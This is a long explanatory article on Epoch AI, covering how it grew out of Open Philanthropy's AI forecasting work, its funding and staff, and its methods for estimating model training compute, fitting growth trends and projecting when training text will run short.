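# Epoch AI and the professionalization of quantitative AI forecasting

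## How the work moved from a funder's analysts to a research organization

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organization that measures trends in artificial intelligence and models where they lead. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish researcher, founded it with six colleagues in 2022. Its staff keep public databases of AI models, chips and data centers, test new models, and publish forecasts, such as when AI developers will run short of training text. Its field is quantitative AI forecasting, the attempt to predict the course of AI from measured inputs and fitted growth rates rather than from opinion alone. Before Epoch existed, a handful of analysts at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, did much of this work because they needed the answers to decide where to give money.

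### The basic quantities

Most of these forecasts start from computation, because researchers can count it and because models that use more of it have tended to perform better. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference compute, the computation used to run the finished model, is a separate quantity. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) puts the start of its trend, in 1952, at about 30,000 FLOP, which a person could work through by hand in a few weeks. It puts the large models of early 2022 at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than nineteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher.

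A quantity that grows exponentially and doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/T each year, so a doubling time of six months means fourfold growth in a year and roughly thousandfold growth in five. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

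Growth in computation is only useful to a forecaster if it buys something predictable. Here scaling laws come in. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data, and a common form is

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, and E the error that remains however large the model gets. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. If the exponent a is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half the A/Nᵃ term, since ten to the power 0.3 is about 2. For a language model the error in question is error at guessing the next piece of a text. Getting from there to what the model can do for a user is a further step, and a harder one.

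Better methods also let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. For example, if methods have improved since 2022 so that a third of the computation now gives the same result, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP amounts to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute in 2022 terms.

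These quantities are enough for a crude forecast. Suppose that an AI able to do some job would need a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run, which is about twenty doublings. The gap would close in ten years if effective compute doubled every six months, and in forty if it doubled every two years. People can argue about both the size of the gap and the rate of growth, but researchers can at least measure past growth.

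### Forecasting inside a grantmaker

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organization spent its first ten years learning about grantmaking, the history of philanthropy and cause selection, or choosing which problems to fund. Forecasting AI was part of cause selection. Open Philanthropy wrote long in-house reports, which it called "worldview investigations", on questions that affect its grants. A central question was when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A funder who expects it within fifteen years has reason to spend quickly on existing people and projects, while one who expects it in sixty has time to train students and found institutes. Surveys of researchers'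 opinions existed, but hardly anyone was estimating dates from measured trends, so Open Philanthropy's own staff began doing so.

The career of Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best known of these reports, shows how closely forecasting was tied to funding decisions. According to Redwood Research's biography *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra's work at the funder included estimating when transformative AI might come and the expected returns to funding in different areas of catastrophic risk. Cotra joined in July 2016 as a research analyst with a degree in electrical engineering and computer science, and worked as a generalist. Open Philanthropy's *Ajeya Cotra* lists earlier projects on the social value of one more housing unit in a city like San Francisco and on whether cage-free housing is really better for hens.

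Two colleagues wrote reports in the same way. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, estimated in 2020 how much computation would match the human brain, and Cotra used that estimate in her report that year on when transformative AI would arrive. Tom Davidson, according to Forethought's page *Tom Davidson*, wrote a series of reports on AI timelines and on whether AI could drive explosive economic growth. He had a master's degree in physics and philosophy and had worked as a data scientist at a startup. A report usually had one named author, who chose the framework, looked for the numbers, made the judgment calls and wrote up the result, sometimes at book length. A reader who disagreed with a step therefore knew whose judgment it was and could usually find the reasoning for it. But doing all this left the author little time to read several hundred papers and work out how much computation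 each model took.

Earlier studies of the growth in AI training compute had covered few systems. The best known, *AI and Compute*, a 2018 blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, used 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. As Sevilla and colleagues recount, in 2019 Girish Sastry and others added ten papers from before 2012 and found a doubling time of about two years for that earlier period. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had since stalled. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive model of 2017, and the doubling time for 2018 to 2020 came out at more than two years.

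A millionfold gap would close in less than six years if the 3.4-month trend continued, but would take more than forty on Lyzhov's figure. Adding seven models was enough to raise doubt about which trend the field was following, and forecasters could not resolve that by arguing the rest of the case carefully.

### From a spreadsheet to an organization

Sevilla came to the problem from outside the funder. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a profile in *Time* magazine (Henshall, 2024), describes how he began a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen in 2020, was stuck at home because of pandemic restrictions, and was surprised to find that nobody was systematically analyzing trends in machine learning. Pablo Villalobos joined him. Years earlier, Villalobos had attended a talk on rationality and AI that Sevilla, then in his first year at university,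 gave at his old high school. In their spare time, they began going through academic papers and recording how much computation and data had gone into each significant model.

Their first public dataset covered parameter counts, not computation. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, an early call for help, Sevilla conceded that the parameter count was hardly the most important thing to know about a model, but it was easy to estimate. The list already had more than a hundred entries. To be included, a system needed, roughly, a paper with over 1,000 citations, an improvement of more than 10 percent on the previous best result, or historical importance, which Sevilla admitted was subjective. These rules were the forerunner of Epoch's later criteria for a "notable" model. The immediate goal was to have one system for each year from 2000 to 2020 in each main domain, such as vision, language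 or games. Sevilla asked volunteers for an hour a week, and they had to be able to calculate the number of parameters in a standard image-recognition network from a description of its architecture.

In July 2021, after the dataset was published, Sevilla again asked for collaborators to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter the details in a spreadsheet. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* reported that the dataset then held 139 systems and was, as far as its compilers knew, the biggest public dataset of its kind. A later analysis, *Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap abridged*, used 237 systems, with data up to 2022.

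This work differed from a worldview investigation in nearly every way. Volunteers did not need a view on transformative AI to fill in a row of the spreadsheet. Several people could work in parallel, and a second person could check an entry against the paper it came from. The dataset could also be extended as new models came out, whereas a finished report starts to go out of date. But the dataset could not answer the funder's question, because a table of parameter counts does not include a forecast.

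Sevilla put the doctorate on hold, and the group moved on to training compute. Their paper of early 2022 had six authors at six different institutions, from St Andrews to Tübingen. It used data on 123 milestone systems, by their estimate three times as many as any previous dataset, and its main finding was that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. In the acknowledgments, Sevilla and colleagues thanked Hernandez, Sastry and Lyzhov, so the paper had some connection to all three of the earlier analyses, two of which came from OpenAI. The acknowledgments also show that Open Philanthropy was by then funding Sevilla. Henshall writes that Sevilla looked for philanthropic money after the paper was received enthusiastically. That is probably right for the organization's funding, but Open Philanthropy was already funding the work of its future director before the organization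 existed.

At a retreat in April 2022, the members decided to set up a research organization and picked the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. They announced it publicly in June. Six of the seven founders had written the compute paper together: Sevilla, Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn. The seventh was Eduardo Infante-Roldán. They proposed to measure trends in machine learning and to build quantitative models of when advanced AI would arrive, which was also the funder's question. The trends would supply the models' parameters, and the models would show which trends most needed measuring.

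Open Philanthropy had ties to Epoch from the start. Davidson, then still on its staff, was one of Epoch's two advisers. The other was Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who with colleagues had warned in 2020 that deep learning's computing needs were outgrowing improvements in hardware. Open Philanthropy also made Epoch a grant of just under $2 million, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, in the month of the announcement.

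### Legal form, staff and spending

Epoch was not a legal entity at first. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor, which meant that it received Epoch's money and took legal responsibility for the project. Rethink Priorities kept a small team for the projects it sponsored and left those projects' spending out of its own totals. The arrangement was a considerable help to Epoch, which a year earlier had been a spreadsheet and a weekly call. In its first impact report, Epoch called the team a core part of its success.

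Epoch left its sponsor in early 2025 and began to operate as an independent charity with its own board. The corporation already existed in 2024. Its tax return for that year, which Siviq has online as *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, lists Besiroglu as president, Davidson as vice president, Sevilla as treasurer and María de la Lama, who runs operations, as secretary. The corporation had revenue of about $180,000 that year and expenses of about $84,000. Epoch as a whole spent $3 million in 2024, so nearly all of its spending must still have passed through the sponsor.

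Early headcounts include part-time staff. The first impact report listed 13 people, equal to nine full-time posts, and Henshall also found 13 employees in June 2024. Epoch made ten hires during 2024 and, in Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*, planned to have 27 full-time employees by the end of 2025 if fundraising went well, but it reached only 21. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, up 70 percent, and Epoch AI (2026) reported raising a little over twice that amount. In April 2026 the staff page, Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, had 23 names. In June a job board, Built In Colorado's *Epoch AI*, listed 30 employees, though such listings are often approximate. Epoch has published no spending figure for 2026, but a large increase looks likely because the donor list in Epoch AI's *Support us* includes a general-support grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving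 in October 2026, more than four times what the organization spent in 2025.

The mix of jobs among the 23 people shows the change more clearly than the headcount. Nine were researchers, counting the head of data. Another nine were engineers, web developers or designers, and four handled operations, finance and personnel. The worldview investigators had colleagues to comment on drafts, but nobody whose job was to keep a public database running after the report came out.

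Three of the seven founders, Sevilla, Ho and Infante-Roldán, were still on the staff page. Among those who left, Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their overseers, and Besiroglu, with three other employees, started Mechanize, a company that produces data for automating work. Soon after Besiroglu's departure, Sevilla insisted in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that incubating companies was not Epoch's purpose and that the organization was neutral on whether advancing AI would be good for the world.

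By then the stated purpose had also broadened. When Epoch announced its launch in 2022, it aimed to clarify when and how transformative AI would be developed. Three years later Sevilla gave the mission as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI, without mentioning transformative AI. The output changed too. In 2025 the staff published 14 reports and papers, 30 percent fewer than the year before, alongside 40 issues of a newsletter and 38 "data insights", each a single chart with a short analysis. A busy official can cite a data insight in a minute, but the format is very different from a book-length report on the date of transformative AI. Epoch did not simply produce more and better worldview investigations, as some might have hoped.

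### What stayed with the funder

Epoch kept ties to the funder's former analysts after the payrolls separated. In January 2026 its board had four members: Sevilla and de la Lama, who work at Epoch, and Davidson and Cotra, who had written the funder's forecasts. The same four were on the staff page in April, and Epoch AI's *María de la Lama*, a profile that was online in November 2026, still describes de la Lama as a board member and now as chief operating officer. Thompson remained an adviser. Neither Davidson nor Cotra works for the funder any longer. Davidson is at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Cotra is at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra was contributing to the strategy for Coefficient Giving's AI grants as recently as 2025. Both board members who are not on Epoch's staff therefore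 come from the tradition that Epoch took over, so they know the work unusually well but are not outsiders to it.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still makes its own estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. In February 2023 it gave Epoch a small separate grant for "worldview investigations" related to AI, the name it used for its own reports, but it did not hand the question over entirely. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its grants for AI governance and policy, told Epoch AI that the funder's strategy depends heavily on AI timelines and that, in updating the analysis, "Epoch reports have been a frequent source of parameter value estimates". Epoch supplies growth rates and other inputs, and the funder's staff combine them and decide what they mean for the budget. Muehlhauser's statement, which Epoch collected in a survey of its users and chose to publish, is good evidence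 that the funder relies on Epoch's numbers, but it doesn't show that the numbers are right.

Other forecasters have also come to rely on Epoch's work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, took the recent rate of software progress for a new timelines model from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines each AI model's results on many tests into a single score. When two forecasts share a source, it is easier to see where they really disagree. But a mistake in the source will affect both, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

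Whether the move has improved forecasting depends on the quality of the data and models, contact with machine learning experts, and independence. The data need to cover far more than the 25 or so systems behind the early trend lines, with errors small enough that adding seven systems no longer changes a doubling time from months to years. Even with excellent data, a forecast can depend on a guess about how much computation transformative AI requires, so better models would make such guesses explicit and produce predictions that later events can check. Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson did not build large models for a living, and neither did most of the volunteers who filled in the spreadsheet, so it matters whether people who do build them now supply figures and correct mistakes before publication. The work also needs to be independent of both the AI companies that commission some of Epoch's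 work and a funder that pays for most of the rest and uses the results to plan its grants.

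## Estimating training compute and fitting the trend

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so a forecaster who wants a growth rate has to estimate it for many models and fit a line through the estimates. *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) described two ways to make these estimates, and Epoch still uses both. One is to count the operations that training must have required, and the other is to calculate how many operations the chips could have performed in the time they ran.

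### Counting operations

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter of a standard model takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, in which the model processes the text and makes its predictions, therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and it takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Together they cost 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

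training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token counts again each time the developer reuses it.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test because Meta disclosed an unusual amount about it. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in Meta's technical report.

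The shortcut needs adjusting for some designs. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so only the parameters in those sub-networks count. For older or less standard networks, staff add up the arithmetic layer by layer. *Estimation*, the methods section of Epoch AI's database documentation, gives a formula for each common type of layer. For example, a fully connected layer that turns N numbers into M numbers uses 2 × N × M FLOP, while a table that converts words into lists of numbers uses none, because the model only looks up a row.

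Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch counts them as two, so those papers' figures must be doubled to match Epoch's. Epoch doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although chips perform the 8-bit one much faster.

### Multiplying chips by time

The second method uses the hardware:

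training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. In large training runs it is typically 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Epoch AI illustrates its method with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, meaning 2,500 days' work for one Nvidia V100 chip, but did not report the number format. Epoch assumes 16-bit numbers because a major company was training the model in 2020. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second in that format, and Epoch assumes 30 percent utilization. Over 2,500 days of 86,400 seconds each, that gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

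Meta disclosed more about Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s to train, or 1.1 × 10¹¹ seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that Meta used, so the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent, which lowers the estimate to between 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵, or 10 to 25 percent above the count of operations. Some of the difference is probably chip time spent on restarts and later stages of training, which a count based on tokens leaves out. Without Meta's utilization figure, the usual range of 30 to 50 percent would have given 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵, which is still close.

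Epoch prefers counting operations where it has the information, because a hardware estimate usually involves a guess about utilization. When Sevilla and colleagues tried both methods on a few papers, the results differed by at most a factor of about two. Estimates are therefore fairly reliable for openly documented models, but less so when a company withholds the inputs.

### Entries, labels and undisclosed models

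Sevilla and colleagues chose systems for the 2022 dataset using much the same tests of importance as for the earlier list of parameter counts, with use in a notable product as another way to qualify. Each system also needed an explicit learning component, experimental results and an advance on the state of the art. Citations take years to accumulate, so they relied on their own judgment for systems from 2020 onward. They found candidates in literature reviews, earlier datasets, conference papers and suggestions from individuals.

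The collection has since grown to more than 3,200 systems, going back to 1950, according to a public summary from Epoch AI, though not all of them are notable models. Epoch AI's *Overview* also identifies frontier models, which ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. A language model now does part of the data entry, such as classifying the number format that developers used, which it did with an error rate of 4 percent in a check on 192 models.

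Each record has a confidence label. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have represented 90 percent confidence intervals. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. The label reflects whichever is least certain of the record's training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A record can be Confident even if staff had to guess the utilization, because the plausible range is narrow. The compute estimate for MedBERT, a medical model, is less certain. Its developers trained it on a single V100 for a week but did not report the number format or how they used the chip's faster circuits, and those choices could change the estimate by a factor of four.

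GPT-4 is in the Speculative category. Epoch estimated its training compute from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. With a Speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI notes in a study of compute thresholds that the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", and this range includes values both above and below that threshold.

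If a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Staff start with models whose training compute they know and, for each of many benchmarks, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then find the compute that the curve associates with the undisclosed model's score. To check the fit, they hold back some of the scores and see whether the estimate stays reasonable. They also consider what they know about the developer's chips. For the leading language models of 2024, they used only comparison models that were at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, since a less efficient model needs more compute for the same score.

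Epoch AI warns users to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are themselves inferred from benchmark scores and the reasoning would be circular. The method also overestimates a developer's compute if its methods have improved faster than those of the comparison models, or if it has put unusual effort into post-training, the stages that follow pretraining on large amounts of text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same error at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. Someone estimating compute from those scores might have inferred that each model had a larger pretraining run than the last.

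### From estimates to a growth rate

Exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the next step is to fit

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × date

by ordinary linear regression, with the date in years. The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude by which compute grows each year. Doubling a quantity adds 0.301 to its logarithm, so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.301 / b. A slope of 0.6 gives a doubling time of six months, or growth by a factor of 10 to the power 0.6, about 4, each year.

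Rounding the slope too early can cause confusion. For the years before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.2, which would mean a doubling time of 18 months, but the unrounded fit gives 21.3 months. For essentially the same trend, they give "roughly every 20 months" in the abstract and 18 months in the conclusion.

If every compute estimate were double the true value, the fitted line would move up but keep the same slope. Random errors add scatter, which matters less as the dataset grows. The slope will be wrong if the error changes over time, for example if estimates are too high for recent models but accurate for older ones.

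The team used the bootstrap, a standard technique, to estimate the uncertainty in their slopes. They refitted the line 1,000 times, each time to a new random sample drawn from the dataset with repeats allowed. They also multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to reflect the disagreement between the two estimation methods. That range was fairly optimistic, since Epoch now allows a factor of 3 even for its Confident records. The random factors were as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, so the resulting intervals don't account for a bias in one direction.

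### Three eras, one of them drawn by eye

The 2022 paper covers 123 systems, of which 121 appear in the main charts. It divides the years since 1952 into three eras:

| Group | Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models before deep learning | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5 times |
| Regular-scale models | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3 times |
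| Large-scale models | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3 times |

The early trend in training compute roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth sped up around 2010 with the arrival of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, appeared in late 2015, followed by a series of models from large companies whose training compute was 100 to 1,000 times the existing trend. Training compute for smaller models kept doubling every five to six months.

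Sevilla and colleagues separated the large models from the rest by looking at the chart, which they called "an intuitive decision", and afterwards found a statistical rule that reproduced the split. The rule counts a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. There is no theoretical reason to prefer 0.76 to 0.5 or 1. They treated unusually small models in a similar way and dropped five of the 123 models from the fits, often systems from new areas such as poker. They also said they were not confident in the distinction between the large and the regular models.

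There is some evidence that large models follow a separate trend. A single line through all 79 models from 2016 to 2022 accounts for only 33 percent of the variation in compute, while separate lines account for 48 percent among the regular models and 66 percent among the large ones. But the team had sorted the models by how far they stood above their contemporaries, and splitting any set of points into a top and a bottom group tends to reduce the scatter within each, even if there is only one trend. The large group is also small. Another fit includes 19 large models instead of 16, and their doubling time changes to 10.7 months, with an interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months. The paper acknowledges that the slower growth among large models might be noise.

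The six-month doubling time is much more robust. Starting the deep learning era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes it from 5.6 to 5.7 months. Including the large models also makes little difference over the whole period, since the 98 models since 2010 together give 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.2. The doubling time is 6.0 months for vision models alone and 4.8 for language models. Only game-playing systems show no clear trend. There are 13 of them, and their interval runs from -4.1 to 35.5 months, where a negative value means that compute fell in that random sample.

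### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, while Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years. Compute would grow by a factor of about 11.5 per year at the first rate and less than 1.4 at the second. Sevilla and colleagues attribute both results to small samples and the assumption of a single trend.

A one-off jump in what companies were willing to spend can look like very fast steady growth when it is spread over six years. Amodei and Hernandez's data started in 2012, before the large models appeared, and ended in 2018, after they had. Six years of growth at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year comes to 3.6 orders of magnitude, and the jump to the large models adds another two or three. A line from a regular model in 2012 to a large one in 2018 therefore rises by roughly 5.6 to 6.6 orders of magnitude, a doubling time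 of 3.9 to 3.3 months.

Lyzhov's comparison began after the jump, with AlphaGo Zero, which used so much training compute for 2017 that GPT-3 only narrowly passed it three years later. AlphaGo Zero strongly influences any analysis of record-setting models. When the 2022 paper includes it and its sibling AlphaGo Master, the records from 2015 to 2022 double about once a year. Without the two, they grow at a pace similar to the 2010 to 2015 rate of one doubling about every seven months. For this reason the authors caution against fitting trends to record-setting models, though they concede in a footnote that the biggest models are arguably the ones to watch because they are the most likely to advance the field.

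A dataset of 123 systems largely settled the dispute for the field as a whole. It was less conclusive for the systems trained with the most compute, where forecasters most needed an answer, because that part of the analysis relied on 16 models and a line drawn partly by eye.

### The revision of 2024 and the present figure

In May 2024 Epoch refitted the trend on a larger database and found that training compute had grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. Compute for the largest models grew at a similar rate. The revision confirmed the earlier estimate of a six-month doubling time for the field, but not the estimate of ten months for large models, which implies growth by a factor of only 2.3 a year.

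Epoch AI's current estimate is slightly higher, with training compute for frontier language models growing about 5 times a year since 2020 (90 percent interval: 4 to 6). At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months (4.6 to 6.0). The largest known training run on its list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Grok 4 can be used to check the forecasts because it came out in July 2025, about three and a half years after the 2022 data end. The large-scale trend stood at 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. Doubling every 9.9 months would bring it to 1.5 × 10²⁵ by July 2025, while growing 4 to 5 times a year would bring it to between 1.0 × 10²⁶ and 2.2 × 10²⁶. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is more than thirty times the slower projection and two to five times the faster one. A record training run should lie somewhat above a line through the middle of its group, so the faster projection did reasonably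 well. The slower one did badly, and would still have been too low by a factor of three if Epoch had overestimated Grok 4's compute tenfold.

The trend since Grok 4 is less clear. The summary that names Grok 4 as the largest known run also links to survey data from July 2026, when the record was a year old. If growth had continued at 5 times a year, the largest run would by then have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either the largest runs are growing more slowly or companies no longer disclose enough for outsiders to recognize a new record, and the database alone isn't enough to tell which.

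### What a final training run leaves out

The database has never covered all the compute used to develop a model. Developers train many trial versions to choose settings such as the number of layers, and papers rarely report how much compute this took. The 2022 dataset therefore recorded only the final run. Leaving out the trials made little difference to the estimated growth rate as long as they took up a steady share of the total.

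Post-training compute is harder to estimate. Epoch records fine-tuning, the further training of an already pretrained model, in a separate column. For years, fine-tuning added little computation to the main training run. Developers then began to put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Formulas based on the number of pretraining tokens leave out this computation. To estimate it, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made and how long each one was, and companies seldom publish either.

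Epoch estimated that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that earlier GPT models had each been roughly two orders of magnitude larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. According to Epoch, OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training instead. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had probably been alarmed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

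GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thought it likely that developing GPT-5 had taken more computation in total, once experiments were included. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Extrapolating from final runs assumes that companies will keep dividing their computation in much the same way, which OpenAI did not do in this case.

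Epoch also predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the company would return to larger runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. GPT-6 is now out, so OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing the model's training compute.

### Anthropic's correction

Companies sometimes correct outsiders. In March 2025, Willison (2025) shared a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted after publication. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger.

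Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a broader correction on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He credited algorithmic progress with much of the gain in capability. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so post-training does not explain the gap.

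A ceiling of 10²⁶ is a fifth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, and a small fraction of what the trend implies for the largest run of 2026. The comparison is not quite fair, because Kaplan was describing most of the year's Claude models, not the biggest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who often publishes such estimates, pointed out in the same LessWrong thread that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

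Nesov's own revision shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Nesov had put the models in Anthropic's Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure can be reached by assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 7.8 × 10¹³ tokens, and applying the usual formula. After Kaplan's article, Nesov suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a quarter as much. For a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a model 30 percent smaller needs about half the compute. Nesov had also assumed 8-bit arithmetic and now considers 16-bit more likely, which halves the number of operations the same chips can perform in a given time. The new figures are also guesses, chosen to fit what Kaplan had disclosed.

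Epoch's methods are subject to the same errors. For a closed model, Epoch's staff must also guess the size, data, number format or hardware, or work backward from benchmark scores. Working from benchmark scores inflates the estimate for a company whose methods are improving quickly. A fourfold error for any one model would fall well within Epoch's Likely band. But if the estimates for a whole company or year all err in the same direction, adding more models doesn't bring the average closer to the truth.

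A fairly large error in the recent estimates would change the growth rate only modestly. Compute that grows 5 times a year from 2020 to 2026 rises by a factor of about 15,600. If the estimates for 2020 are right and those for 2026 are three times too high, the true rise is about 5,200-fold, or 4.2 times a year, which is still inside Epoch's interval. If the 2026 estimates were ten times too high, growth would be 3.4 times a year, which is below the interval.

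The estimated level of training compute is more fragile, and some uses of the data depend on it. backslashN called Kaplan's figures bad news for proposed international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a developer who needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP for a leading model can use a smaller cluster that is easier to hide. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Epoch cannot use its database to answer that for Anthropic's models without better figures from the company, because an upper limit on "most" of them is not enough to fill in any single model's entry.

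## Projecting the limits of text, power and chips

Training compute cannot grow four- or fivefold a year indefinitely. A training run needs text, electricity and chips, and developers' use of them has been growing faster than the supply. To estimate when one of them will run short, a forecaster estimates the supply and the growth in use, then finds the date at which the two curves cross. For a fixed stock and steady growth,

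years to exhaustion = ln(stock ÷ present use) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the stock is growing too, the growth factor of use has to be divided by that of the stock.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, used this procedure to forecast when language models would run out of human-written text. They revised the forecast in 2024, estimating the usable stock of public text at about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens, a fortieth of the stock, and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach the size of the stock in 4.2 years (ln 40 ÷ ln 2.4), in 2028.

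The date when text runs out depends much more on how fast datasets grow than on how much text exists. Twice as much text would last only nine or ten months longer. If datasets grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same text would last nine years.

### The first forecast

In 2022 the team made two projections of demand for text, measured in words. The first extended the historical trend, in which the largest datasets had reached about 2 trillion words and were doubling every 15.8 months (a factor of 1.7 a year). The second estimated dataset sizes from forecasts of training compute. Under the scaling laws of the time, a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the dataset in equal proportion, so the ideal dataset grows with the square root of compute.

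Supply was harder to estimate. The team separated high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages, from everything else that people write online. For the wider category, they combined five estimates based on figures such as the number of internet users and the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. These ranged from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ words, and the team trusted the highest ones least.

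For high-quality text, they examined the contents of three well-known training datasets. About half was scraped from the web, and most of the rest was books, papers, code and news. They estimated how much text existed in books, papers and public code, assumed these make up 30 to 50 percent of a high-quality dataset, and arrived at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

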